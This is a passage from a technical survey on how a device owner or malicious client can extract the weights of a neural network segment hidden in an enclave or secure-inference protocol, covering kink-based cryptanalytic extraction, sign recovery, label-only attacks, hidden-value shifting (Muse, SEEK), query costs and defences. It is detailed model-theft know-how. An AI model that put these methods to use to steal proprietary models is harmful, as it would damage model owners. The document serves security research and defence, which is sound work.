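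Once the owner has found a kink, they can measure the slope in every coordinate direction on each side of it. The slopes of v₂ are (1, 0, −1) just before (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) just after. The difference, (0, 1, 1), gives the weights of u₂, the neuron that switched.

Negative entries can let an attacker find the neurons' kinks with fewer queries. Daniely and Granot study a layer of n neurons whose outputs the network combines into one number. With entries of either sign, the attacker can find every neuron's kink along a single axis. With nonnegative entries, a kink may lie on the missing half of that axis, so the attacker has to search the positive half of all d axes. This raises the search part of their query bound from order n log(1/δ) to order dn log(1/δ), where δ measures how well separated the kinks are. Measuring the weights takes about nd more queries either way. In a wide layer,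 the total bound grows by a factor of about log(1/δ), or 20 if δ is a millionth. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so a better nonnegative search might narrow the gap.

The method ignores any neuron with no kink in the nonnegative region, because such a neuron is linear or zero there. It also assumes no kink falls at the origin, which excludes special cases such as w = (1, −1) with b = 0.

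### Scale and order

The rescaling and swapping that rule out exact extraction in the thermometer model are possible for any ReLU neurons whose outputs pass through another shielded layer. The scale factor can be any positive number, and n neurons can be ordered in n! ways. No query, natural or crafted, can distinguish the resulting versions, because they all compute the same function.

Attackers resolve the scaling ambiguity by choosing a convention. Daniely and Granot set every outgoing weight to 1 or −1, while Ito and colleagues scale each neuron's incoming weight vector to length 1. Neither convention makes the copy worse. When the ReLU outputs leave the enclave directly, the owner sees each neuron's output in its own position and at its true scale, so there is no ambiguity to resolve.

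Flipping the sign of a neuron's weights does not simply flip the sign of its output, because max(0, −z) is not −max(0, z). At a kink, the slope changes by the same amount whether a neuron with weights (0, 1, 1) switches on or one with weights (0, −1, −1) switches off. Daniely and Granot use the identity z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which implies that a copy of a neuron with the wrong sign is off by only a linear function. They include that function as a separate term.

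### Low-precision segments

Models for phones often run in 8-bit integers, which have 256 levels. The designer typically runs real data through the model, records the range of each activation and spreads the levels over that range. Suppose the segment's inputs ranged from 0 to 6 in that data. If the boundary carries 8-bit values, the owner cannot send −1 or 100. If it carries floating-point numbers and the enclave converts them on arrival, −1 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 6.

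Capping entries at 6 limits the use of large probes to overcome a negative bias. A neuron with w = (0.1, −1) and b = −1 would return 1 for the activation (20, 0). With the cap, its result before the ReLU is at most −0.4, so it is never active. Real activations have the same cap, so again the thief loses no fidelity by leaving the neuron out.

Outputs can saturate too. If the output range is 0 to 12, the neuron with w = (1, 2) and b = 0.5 should return 18.5 for (6, 6), but the owner reads 12. Like a zero, a saturated output gives only an inequality, so the owner needs probes whose results fall between the ends of the range.

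Rounding also makes kinks much harder to locate. A binary search along an axis with 256 levels can halve the interval only eight times. In this example, one input level is about 0.024 and one output level about 0.047, so moving the input of a neuron with a weight of 1 by one level may not change its output. The owner has to measure slopes over longer distances, which increases the chance of crossing another kink. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* assumes 64-bit arithmetic, as do Chen and colleagues, so their results don't reliably indicate how many queries an 8-bit segment would take.

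An owner who can read a single layer's outputs directly doesn't need to find kinks, and the weights' limited precision helps. Suppose the possible weights are 0.01 apart and the owner knows the bias. With one input entry set to 6, neighbouring weights give results that differ by 0.06. This is more than one output level, so the owner can tell the weights apart as long as the neuron is active and its output doesn't saturate.

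## Does direct access to the middle make a segment of several layers easier to recover?

Write access makes the first layer of a shielded segment much easier to recover, because the owner can choose every number that enters it. It helps less with later layers, whose inputs still depend on the weights and ReLUs of the layers before them.

The best evidence comes from attacks that recover whole ReLU networks from their inputs and outputs, one layer at a time. Partway through such an attack, the attacker knows the front layers and is trying to recover the next one. The owner of a device whose front layers are exposed starts from the same position.

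### Recovering the thermometer segment

In the thermometer model, layers 2 and 3 are in the enclave. An owner who can write to the segment and read its outputs can recover both layers with the method of *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*:

1. Find the kinks. Along the crafted activations (0, 0, t), the output v₂ has the two kinks found earlier, at t = 1 and t = 2.
2. Recover the weights up to sign and scale. Just before t = 2, v₂ changes at rates of 1, 1 and 0 as the owner raises h₁, h₂ and h₃ in turn. Just after, the rates are 0, 1 and 1. The difference, (−1, 0, 1), is a multiple of the weights of the neuron that switched. The neuron's result is zero at the kink, which gives the bias. So it has either weights (1, 0, −1) and bias 2, or weights (−1, 0, 1) and bias −2. The kink at t = 1 similarly leaves (0, 1, 1) with bias −1, or the negative of all four numbers.
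3. Resolve the signs. Starting at the kink (0, 0, 2), the owner changes only h₁, which has no effect on the other neuron. Raising h₁ by 1 changes v₂ from 1 to 2, but lowering it by 1 leaves v₂ at 1. The neuron therefore switches on as h₁ rises, and its weights are (1, 0, −1). Changing h₂ at the other kink settles the second sign.
4. Peel the layer off. The owner can now compute u₁ and u₂ for any activation and treat them as known inputs to layer 3. The activations (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) reach layer 3 as (2, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and v₁ is 4, 2 and 1. Only the weights (2, −1) with no bias fit. The same three queries give the weights of v₂.

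If the segment had more layers, the owner would go back to step 1 and treat layer 3 as the new first layer.

Step 1 is harder in practice because kinks from different layers appear along the same line. The output v₁ has a kink at t = 5/3, where its own ReLU switches off. At that point the slopes jump by a multiple of (2, −1, −3), which mixes the weights of both layer-2 neurons.

The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* identifies first-layer kinks by looking for repeated vectors. A first-layer neuron gives the same vector, up to scale, at each of its kinks, while a deeper neuron's vector usually varies with which earlier neurons are active. To see every neuron at least twice, the attacker has to collect many more than N log N kinks, where N is the number of neurons in the network.

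Daniely and Granot instead use geometry to tell first-layer neurons from second-layer ones. The kinks of a first-layer neuron form a flat surface across the whole input space, while the surface for a second-layer neuron bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches on or off. Their algorithm extends each flat surface past the others and checks whether the kink is still there, as it would be for a first-layer neuron.

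### Why deeper layers are harder

Without write access, even the segment's first layer is a deeper layer, because it sits behind the exposed layers. Suppose the owner of the thermometer model types in readings x₁ and x₂ and still reads v₂. When both readings are positive, the activation is (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂), which the owner can move in only two independent directions. The first neuron has a kink at x₂ = 2. From the slopes there, the owner can tell that w₁ + w₃ = 0 but can't determine all three weights.

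The owner has to find another kink of the same neuron, for instance at the nonsensical readings (−1, 3). The activation there has the form (0, x₂, x₁ + x₂), and the slopes give w₃ = w₂ + w₃, so w₂ = 0. The owner therefore needs two kinks to recover (1, 0, −1) up to sign and scale, whereas one was enough with write access.

The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* does the same on a larger scale. The attacker takes small random steps in the model's input, uses the layers already recovered to compute how the next layer's inputs change, and solves linear equations for the weights. On average, half of the neurons in the preceding layer output zero, and the attacker can't learn the weights on those neurons from that kink. The attacker therefore combines partial weight vectors from several kinks. This works only if the vectors overlap, because the shared entries fix the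 relative scale and help confirm that the kinks belong to the same neuron.

An owner with write access faces this problem one layer later. Suppose layer 2 had a third neuron, u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ + 1). Its value before the ReLU always equals the sum of the other two, so no crafted activation can change one of the three alone. Whenever all three neurons are active, layer 3 receives u₃ = u₁ + u₂, and the owner can't separate layer 3's weights on them. The owner also needs queries that turn some of the neurons off, such as (0, 1, 3), which gives (u₁, u₂, u₃) = (0, 3, 2). A layer with more neurons than inputs always has dependencies like this.

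Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, measured how much control an attacker loses with depth. They trained an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. For random inputs, they counted the independent directions in which a small change to the input could move each layer's output. The average was 127 after the first layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third and 68 from the fourth onwards. The number can't rise with depth, because a later layer can't restore a direction that an earlier one has blocked.

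If the enclave held layers 5 and 6 of this network, write access would let the owner change the input to layer 5 in 256 directions instead of about 68. Inactive neurons in layer 5 would reduce that number again at the input to layer 6. The owner could avoid this loss by finding an activation that switches on every neuron in layer 5, which is usually possible if the layer is no wider than its input. This doesn't generally work for layer 6, because its inputs can't be negative. Write access could therefore give the owner full control over small changes to the inputs of the first two shielded layers, but not reliably to the input of a third.

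Signs also become harder to recover with depth. Step 3 needs a move that affects only one neuron in its layer. When there is no such move, the attack from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* tries every combination of signs. The number of queries grows linearly, but the computing time doubles with each additional neuron, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. The attacker estimates slopes from nearby queries, so the first layer's weights are accurate only to about one part in a million. By the second layer, the error grows to about one part in 10,000, which can prevent the attacker from recovering a third layer. To avoid this, the attacker locates the kinks again, more precisely, after each layer. A device's owner has exact copies of the front layers, so errors build up only inside the segment.

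Side-channel attacks, which use leaks such as timing or power consumption, show a similar contrast. A 2025 study of enclaves recovered the first layer fully but deeper layers only in part.

### From small networks to a million parameters

In 2020, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* assumed the attacker knew the architecture, could send any input and could read the network's output in 64-bit precision. The largest network it recovered had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took under an hour and about 3 million queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input.

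The deeper networks were much smaller. One with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons had 4,020 parameters and took about 370,000 queries. Another with three hidden layers had 1,110 parameters and took about 230,000. The three-layer network therefore needed roughly 205 queries per parameter, compared with 30 for the large single-layer network, although the difference in size probably explains part of the gap. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the new attack recovered the parameters with about 140,000 queries, while an earlier method by Rolnick and Körding used about 33 million and failed in all ten attempts.

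Daniely and Granot followed in 2021 with a proof for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers and output a weighted sum of the second layer's results. The number of queries and the running time of their algorithm grow only polynomially with the widths of the layers. The algorithm assumes that outputs are exact, that the weights have no special coincidences, that the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and that any small change in a single first-layer neuron changes the output. The last condition holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first, but many real networks don't have that shape.

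Canales-Martínez and colleagues then removed the exponential search for signs. Their main method starts at a neuron's kink and changes the input in the direction that affects this neuron most. On the side where the neuron is inactive, the ReLU blocks its part of the change, so the output usually moves less. The attacker compares the output changes in the two opposite directions at 200 kinks and chooses the sign by majority vote.

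The researchers roughly estimate that this signal's strength is proportional to the square root of the share of directions the attacker controls. With 68 directions out of 256, it would be about half as strong as with full control. That was enough for the eight-layer classifier, which had about 1.2 million parameters. The method got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, all for neurons it had marked as uncertain. The researchers also had faster methods for the first two hidden layers and the last. They put the total time at about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores.

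However, the experiment recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already knew all the weights up to sign and scale. Finding the weights up to sign and scale took most of the time in a later end-to-end attack on networks with no more than 100 hidden neurons, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The half-hour is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to steal the whole classifier.

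### Attacks that see only labels

An owner who can write to the segment but not read its output may see only the app's final label. The owner then cannot get the slopes in step 2, because small changes to the activation almost never change the label.

Carlini and colleagues instead use the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches and usually bends where one does. Their attack follows the boundary until it bends, which reveals a kink. They recovered a classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The previous label-only attack had recovered at most four neurons. They describe the number of queries and the computing time as polynomial in the size of the network.

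In October 2025, Ito and colleagues disputed that this holds for deep networks. The attacker must observe each neuron switching, but the kink where it switches may lie in a region that the earlier ReLUs make unreachable, or in one so narrow that finding it takes an exponential number of queries. Missing a single neuron that is almost always active is enough to spoil the recovery of later layers.

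The same researchers propose a remedy called cross-layer extraction. The attacker recovers the neuron's effect from kinks in the next layer, which are easier to find, instead of waiting for the neuron to switch. The copy is then correct as long as the neuron stays in its usual state. Ito and colleagues found that the problem gets worse with depth, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active neurons in their trained eight-layer classifier.

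Write access would help recover neurons in the segment's first layer that no model input can switch off, because the owner could write activations that the front layers never produce. But a thief who only wants a working model doesn't need to know where such a neuron would switch.

### Hiding the architecture

These attacks mostly assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the hidden layers, which an enclave could conceal. In September 2026, Shen, Chen and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that concealing them gives little protection. Their attack guesses a layer's width and increases the guess until it is too large. The extra neurons don't exist, so their weights come out as zero when the attack solves for the next layer. A second version stops at the first width where the sign test in step 3 works for every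 neuron, which is the correct width.

The second version works only if no layer is wider than the one before it. On the network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, it used about 560,000 queries, compared with 690,000 when the researchers ran the 2020 attack with the architecture known. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 55,000 parameters, the first version took 14 million queries and two and a half hours, and the second took 8 million queries and 44 minutes. The owner of a partitioned model would have slightly less to guess, because the tensors at the boundary show the width of the segment's input and, with read access, the width of its output.

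### The same segment reached in three ways

Suppose again that the enclave holds layers 5 and 6 of the eight-layer classifier and the owner knows all the other layers. The two shielded layers have 131,584 parameters, or 131,328 after fixing an arbitrary scale for each neuron in layer 5. The table compares three cases, in which the owner can use only the model's input, can write to the segment, or can both write to the segment and read its output. In the first two cases, the owner sees the classifier's ten final scores.

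| | Through the model's input | Writing to the segment | Writing and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directions at the entrance to layer 5 | About 68 | 256 | 256 |
| Weights of a layer-5 neuron from one kink | Some | All | All |
| Queries for the signs in layer 5, once the other weights are known | About 153,600 | 257 | 257 |
| Queries for the signs in layer 6 | About 153,600 | 257 | None |
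| Layers whose kinks the owner sees but can't predict | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 and 6 |
| Numbers returned by each query | 10 | 10 | Up to 256 |
| Fewest queries, by counting equations | 13,133 | 13,133 | 513 |

The majority vote uses three queries at each of 200 kinks for each of 256 neurons, for a total of 153,600 queries, excluding the search for kinks. The figure of 257 comes from a simpler method by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, which solves one system of linear equations for a whole layer. When queries enter at the model's input, this method works for the first two hidden layers of their classifier. With write access, it should work for the first two layers of the segment, wherever the segment lies.

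Writing therefore cuts the queries for signs by a factor of about 600 but does not change the minimum in the last row. Reading reduces that minimum by a factor of about 26, because each query returns up to 256 numbers instead of 10. An owner who could only read would get this reduction too, and would also see each layer-6 neuron's output separately. The extra outputs would probably make the majority vote more reliable, so it might need fewer than 200 kinks per neuron, and the gain from writing would then be smaller than 600.

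Write access also matters less when the segment starts early. Daniely and Granot show that an attacker who knows the first layer can compute a model input for any nonnegative activation, provided the layer's weights can produce any combination of results. If the enclave held layers 2 and 3 of the same classifier, the owner could probably do this through layer 1, which reduces 3,072 inputs to 256. The app would have to accept arbitrary numbers as pixels. Write access would then add only activations with negative entries. The argument fails for ResNet-18, whose first layer produces more numbers than it receives.

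### What is proved

A segment that the owner can write to is an ordinary network whose input is the boundary tensor, so theorems about whole networks apply to it. If the owner can also read the output of a two-layer segment, summing its outputs gives the kind of three-layer network that Daniely and Granot study. Their theorem guarantees recovery with a polynomial number of queries, provided the segment meets their conditions and accepts inputs with negative entries. Their proof doesn't cover a segment with three or more ReLU layers, or one whose output the owner sees only after it passes through more hidden layers.

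The size of the savings in the table is inferred, because none of these attacks wrote activations into the middle of a network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured the loss of directions, and tested both sign methods, from the network's own input. The closest measurements of what writing activations into the middle saves come from secure inference. An attack would also probably need far more queries than the minimums in the last row. With one output number per query, counting equations gives a minimum of about one query per parameter, but the attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* used about 24 to 310 per parameter.

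Direct access should help less with longer segments. Write access gives full control over the inputs of only the first layer or two, and read access mainly makes the last layer easier to recover. The layers in between would be about as hard to recover as deep layers in any other network.

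## How much did control over intermediate values save where it has been measured?

Researchers have measured the savings in secure inference, where a client queries a server's model through cryptographic protocols. A client who could alter the values between layers copied networks with 22 to 312 times fewer calls to the whole model than an attacker who could only choose the inputs. However, this client could alter values at every layer and read only the final output. The owner of a device with a shielded middle segment can set only the values entering the segment and perhaps read those leaving it, so the savings may not carry over.

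### How a client shifts hidden values

Many of the faster protocols go through the network one layer at a time. The server computes each linear layer on encrypted numbers. This kind of encryption can't easily handle a ReLU, so the client and server compute the ReLUs jointly, each holding one share of every value. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) gives the usual definition of additive secret sharing, which splits a value x into x − r and r, where r is a random number. Because the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, neither share alone reveals anything about x.

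Suppose the value entering a ReLU is −1 and the server's random number is 7, so the client holds −8. If the client uses 2 instead, the joint computation works on 2 + 7 = 9. The client has raised the hidden value by 10 without knowing what it was. Chen and Fan point out that the client can also alter its share of the ReLU's output before encrypting it for the next linear layer. The server can't detect either change, because it sees only encrypted numbers and its own shares.

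The client can set the inputs of every layer to exact values. A large negative shift before the ReLU makes the output zero, and the client can then add any number. Protocols with this weakness are designed for "semi-honest" clients, which may study the messages they receive but always follow the protocol.

### Removing the ReLUs

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a client could gain by breaking the protocol's rules. In the attack, the client adds a large constant C to each value y entering a ReLU and subtracts C from the value coming out. As long as y + C isn't negative, max(0, y + C) − C = y, so the ReLU passes every value through unchanged. If the client does this at every ReLU, the network becomes a chain of linear layers.

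Suppose a server hosted all four layers of the thermometer model and returned the two final scores. The client would start with the last layer and work backwards:

1. Layer 4. The client sets v₁ and v₂ to 1 and 0, and reads the scores (3, 1). With 0 and 1, the scores are (1, 2). These are the layer's four weights.
2. Layer 3. The client sets u₁ and u₂ to 0 and 1, so the values before layer 3's ReLUs are −1 and 1. Left alone, the ReLU would turn the −1 into 0. The client adds 10 to both values before the ReLUs and subtracts 10 afterwards, and the scores are (−2, 1). Given layer 4's weights, only −1 and 1 produce these scores, so they are the weights that layer 3 applies to u₂. One more call gives the weights on u₁.
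3. Layers 2 and 1. The client repeats the procedure, with the later ReLUs neutralised in the same way.

The model's last two layers have no biases. If a layer has biases, calling it with all inputs set to zero reveals them.

Each call returns one number per class, which gives the client one equation per class. If a hidden layer has 256 neurons and the network has ten classes, the client can use large negative shifts to block all but ten of the neurons and then solve for those ten. Chen and Fan give the number of calls as 1/n_c per parameter, where n_c is the number of classes.

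Depth doesn't appear in this formula because the client never has to search for a kink. The layers between the target and the output form a linear map that the client already knows, so an extra layer adds only the calls needed for its own parameters. In the black-box attacks on whole networks, by contrast, extra layers made kinks harder to sort and errors larger.

The client also recovers the exact weights, which is impossible from a network's ordinary inputs and outputs because swapping or rescaling neurons can leave the outputs unchanged. By setting u₁ to 1, the client selects a particular neuron and measures its weights at their true scale, so either change would alter the observations.

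### The networks behind the 22 to 312

*FaultyGarble*, by Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues, lists how many calls the Muse attack needs for four small networks, each with a single output and no biases. The black-box figures come from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, which described the best black-box attack at the time.

| Inputs, then neurons per layer | Calls with control over hidden values | Black-box calls | Ratio |
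|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | about 602,000 | 24 |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | about 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 620 | about 140,000 | 227 |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | about 65,500 | 312 |

The abstract of Lehmkuhl and colleagues' paper gives the range as 22 to 312. In slides for a talk on the same work, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues give 24 to 312, which matches the table. They also report running the attack on networks with 60 times as many parameters as those the black-box attack had handled.

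The numbers in the second column are the networks' parameter counts, because the Muse attack needs one call per parameter when the network has one output. The ratio therefore equals the number of calls per parameter that the black-box attack used. It is high for the two networks with two hidden layers because the black-box attack needed more calls per parameter on them, not because the Muse attack needed fewer.

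Control over hidden values reduced the client's calls to one per unknown, the minimum when each call returns one number. A better black-box attack would shrink the ratio, which limits what we can conclude from the range.

Both attackers read only the final output, though, so the reduction comes from writing intermediate values rather than from seeing more of the network.

### When the client sees only a label

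Chen and Fan's attack, SEEK, works even if the server returns only the winning class. It measures a hidden value by checking how far the client can shift it before the winning class changes.

The client first needs a tie between two classes. Suppose it sets u₁ and u₂ to 0 and 1 again. The values before layer 3's ReLUs are −1 and 1, the values after them are 0 and 1, and the scores are (1, 2), so class 2 wins. The client then adds to v₁ until the label flips, and finds by bisection that this happens at 0.5, where both scores are 2.5.

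Next, the client adds an amount t to the first neuron's value before its ReLU. Up to t = 1, the ReLU still returns zero and the tie holds. Just above 1, v₁ rises and breaks the tie, so the hidden value was −1.

To find a positive value, such as the second neuron's, the client subtracts t before the ReLU and adds t after it. The two changes cancel until t reaches 1. Beyond that, the ReLU's output stays at zero but the client still adds t, so v₂ rises and the tie breaks, which shows that the hidden value was 1. Together, the two results give the weights that layer 3 applies to u₂.

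Checking a tie takes two calls. The client very slightly raises the score of class 1 in one call and the score of class 2 in the other. If the tie holds, each call returns the class whose score was raised. Chen and Fan compare their method to "safe-error" attacks on cryptographic hardware, in which the attacker causes a fault and learns from whether the result stays the same.

The client doesn't need to know any other layer's weights, because it checks only whether the decision changed. It can therefore attack the layers in any order, or all at once from many accounts, and an error in one layer doesn't spread to the next. It can recover every layer exactly except the last, where it can learn only the differences between the classes' weights, but only these differences affect the label.

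Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The attack took an average of 45.8 calls per parameter, with an average relative error of about 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. Weight errors tended to be larger in layers closer to the output, except for the last layer. This happened because a shift in those later layers occasionally moved both tied scores by almost the same amount, leaving the tie in place. Repeating the measurement from a different tie reduces this problem.

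The attack uses many of its calls to increase precision. Each check takes two calls, so 45.8 calls provide at most about 23 yes-or-no answers, including those used to find a tie. An error of 0.004% corresponds to roughly 15 bits of precision. A thief who accepted less precise weights could stop each search early and save about two calls for each bit of precision given up.

At this rate, copying all of ResNet-18 would take about 536 million calls. That is more than 400 calls for each of the roughly 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, the dataset Chen and Fan's network was trained on. Real secure inference is also slow. *Fusion* (2023) reports 8.7 minutes and about 10 GiB of traffic for one prediction by ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, over a long-distance connection. Even at one minute per call, 536 million consecutive calls would take about a thousand years. Chen and Fan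 tested a PyTorch version of the network, where calls are fast. Their result shows that the protocol doesn't hide the weights, but stealing a network this size through a real service would be impractical.

### Calls per parameter across methods

Chen and Fan also compare earlier attacks by calls per parameter, and the table below shows five of their entries. The row for training a substitute refers to the work of Jagielski and colleagues, and the row for one-layer models refers to an attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The search for kinks is the black-box attack discussed above, and the last two rows are Muse and SEEK.

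| Method | What the attacker sees | Aim | Calls per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a substitute | Labels | Fidelity | Far below 1 |
| Solving a one-layer model | Labels | Functional equivalence | 20 to 50 |
| Searching for kinks, up to four layers | Scores | Functional equivalence | About 200 |
| Shifting hidden values | Scores | Exact weights | 1 / number of classes |
| Shifting hidden values | Labels | Exact weights | About 50 |

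The methods differ in their outputs and aims, so most pairs of rows aren't comparable. The kink search and Muse are the closest match, but even for them the figure of 200 is only a rough summary, because the number of queries the black-box attack needed varied so much between networks.

Among the attacks that see only labels, SEEK needs about as many calls per parameter on a deep network as it takes to solve a model with a single layer. This illustrates how control over hidden values lets the client measure each layer as if the others weren't there. It is unclear how many calls SEEK saves, because the comparison includes no black-box attack that recovers the parameters of a deep network from labels alone.

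Training a substitute needs far fewer calls than the other two attacks that see only labels, but it aims only for fidelity. At 0.1 calls per parameter, which is probably generous, it would take about 1.2 million calls for ResNet-18, compared with SEEK's 536 million. A thief who sees only labels and wants only a working model therefore has little reason to measure every weight, even with full control over the hidden values. If the server returns scores, measuring every weight can take fewer calls than training a substitute. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Muse's rate would be 1/1,000 of a call per parameter, or about 12,000 calls for ResNet-18.

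### Stopping the client from writing

The usual defence against these attacks is to authenticate the shares. The server picks a secret key α, and the two sides hold shares of αx as well as of x. Suppose α is 7 and x is 3, so the second value is 21. A client who raises x to 4 also has to raise the second value to 28, but can't know to add 7 without the key. Real protocols draw the key from a range too large for guessing to work. In the version Fang and colleagues use, the client gets the final output only if the values pass the server's check.

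Lehmkuhl and colleagues built their Muse protocol on this idea. Muse adds a step to the joint computation of the ReLUs that gives the client the encoded inputs for a ReLU only if the client's shares are valid. Most of the additional work happens before the client's input arrives. After that, Muse is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Over the whole protocol, however, *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Muse needs at least 15 times the computation and communication of Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it extends.

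Later protocols brought the cost down quickly:

- Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC*, sent 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster.
- Xu and colleagues made SIMC another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster on several standard image classifiers.
- Fang and colleagues cut SIMC's communication by up to 94% and its delay by up to 43%.

Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer, which is secure against parties that break the protocol, matches or beats the online speed of leading semi-honest systems on the language models BERT and GPT-2. Semi-honest systems are secure only if every party follows the protocol. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to trust clients to do so.

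Chen and Fan also mention protocols that compute the whole network in a fixed number of exchanges, which leave the client no hidden values to alter. They expect shuffling the values within a layer to offer little protection, because it would increase the work their attack requires by only a constant factor.

Authentication stops the client from altering hidden values, but it doesn't help if those values leak. Fang and colleagues found that SIMC could reveal the inputs and outputs of its ReLU layers if a developer combined it with a certain kind of reusable encrypted circuit. The client could then recover each linear layer by ordinary regression, without altering anything. When they tried this on a fully connected layer of a seven-layer image classifier, the recovered weights and biases had a mean squared error below 0.0001, which agrees with the algebra for a single shielded linear layer.

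The defence can also fail if it runs on a chip in the client's possession. Hashemi and colleagues consider this case for a protocol that already resists rule-breaking clients. They used a laser to turn one of the chip's instructions into another, which exposed a weight in the last layer. In simulation, they also made a ReLU pass negative values. They calculate that the full attack would need as many calls as Muse's, plus 200,832 successful faults for the network with 100,480 parameters.

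### Manipulating a prediction instead of copying the model

Some malicious clients may only want to change a prediction, for instance to get past a face-recognition lock. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) designed such an attack on secure inference in *RobPI*. The attack alters the image a little at a time, starting with its coarsest patterns, and keeps each change that lowers the score of the correct class.

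The attack changes only the model's input, so its results don't measure how much writing to hidden layers saves. The largest reduction in the experiments was from about 300 queries to about 200, for attacks that aimed at a specific wrong class on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. That is smaller than the reduction given in the paper's abstract, which is 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. The success rate improved more clearly, from at most 74% to 94%.

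The proposed defence adds random noise to the final scores, which misleads an attacker who is comparing two nearly equal scores. Together with noise during training, it stopped about 92% of these targeted attacks. Sending each altered image several times and averaging the scores gave the attacker only a modest advantage, because the repeats counted towards a fixed limit of 300 queries. An attacker copying the model may have no such limit and could then reduce the noise by averaging, so the defence would probably slow an attack like Muse's but not stop it.

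### What carries over to a shielded segment

The black-box attacker in the comparison with Muse could already send any numbers into the network's first layer. An owner with write access to a shielded segment can do the same to the segment's first layer. With respect to the segment, the owner is therefore in the same position as the black-box attacker, not the client who needed 22 to 312 times fewer calls.

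The client's advantage came from writing on both sides of every ReLU. If an enclave holds layers 2 and 3 of the thermometer model, the owner can choose h₁, h₂ and h₃ but can't raise the value entering u₁'s ReLU and lower the result afterwards, because both points are inside the enclave. The ReLU still blocks negative values, and the owner still has to look for kinks. The measured range is therefore weak evidence of what write access saves on a segment of several layers. The owner's gain comes from skipping the exposed front layers, and none of these experiments measured it.

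A partition that masks values and sends them to the GPU to compute the linear layers is more like secure inference, because the owner can shift hidden values at many points in the network. The attack would carry over best if the owner could shift values both before and after a ReLU and the enclave didn't check the GPU's results.

Being able to read intermediate values helps the owner, because each query may then return hundreds of numbers, while Muse's client gets only one per class. But an owner who can read these values and can't set them gets the same benefit.

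The owner also has fewer weights to recover, since the exposed layers are already known, and each query is much faster. If a phone took 10 milliseconds per query, it could run 536 million queries in about two months. An attack that would take centuries through a secure-inference service could be feasible on a device the attacker holds, unless the enclave limits the number of queries.

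## Do off-distribution activations help to train a substitute?

An attacker who only wants a working copy of the segment can train their own network, the substitute, on inputs and outputs collected from it, without solving for the weights. Off-distribution probes, which are activations unlike those real data produce, help only if what the substitute learns from them carries over to real data. The experiments below queried models with images and did not write activations directly. In them, this approach worked for simple tasks and short segments. On harder targets, the attack needed millions of queries or failed.

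### Two different errors

Let F be the shielded segment and S_θ the substitute, where θ stands for the substitute's weights. Training looks for the θ that minimises

L_q(θ) = E_{h∼q} ‖S_θ(h) − F(h)‖²,

which is the average squared difference between the two outputs over activations h drawn from the query distribution q. The thief cares about a different average,

L_p(θ) = E_{h∼p} ‖S_θ(h) − F(h)‖²,

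taken over the distribution p of real activations. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, make the same distinction for image classifiers. There, the error that matters is how often the copy and the original choose different labels on the original's own kind of data.

A small training loss guarantees a small real error only if the queries cover the real activations densely enough. If p(h) is never more than C times q(h), then L_p is at most C times L_q. Suppose the activation is a single number, with real values spread evenly over [0, 1] and probes over [−10, 10]. The densities are 1 and 1/20, so C is 20. With ten such numbers, C is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Activations in image networks have thousands of numbers, so with broad probes the guarantee is useful only if the training loss is practically zero.

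### Copying a segment that squares its input

Suppose the segment computes a² from a single number a, with the same ranges as before. The attacker trains a linear substitute, which can only represent a straight line.

| | Fitted to probes in [−10, 10] | Fitted to real activations in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear substitute | 33.3 everywhere | a − 1/6 |
| Mean squared error on the probes | 889 | 2,044 |
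| Mean squared error on real activations | 1,089 | 1/180, or about 0.006 |

Each line is the best fit to its own data. But the line fitted to the probes is useless on real activations, where the true output is never above 1. More probes wouldn't help, because that line is already the best fit to them.

A quadratic substitute, c₀ + c₁a + c₂a², has the right form. The outputs at any three different values of a determine its coefficients, so it is exact whether the attacker chose 0, 0.5 and 1 or −10, 0 and 10. If the outputs contain rounding errors, the more widely spaced values give more accurate coefficients.

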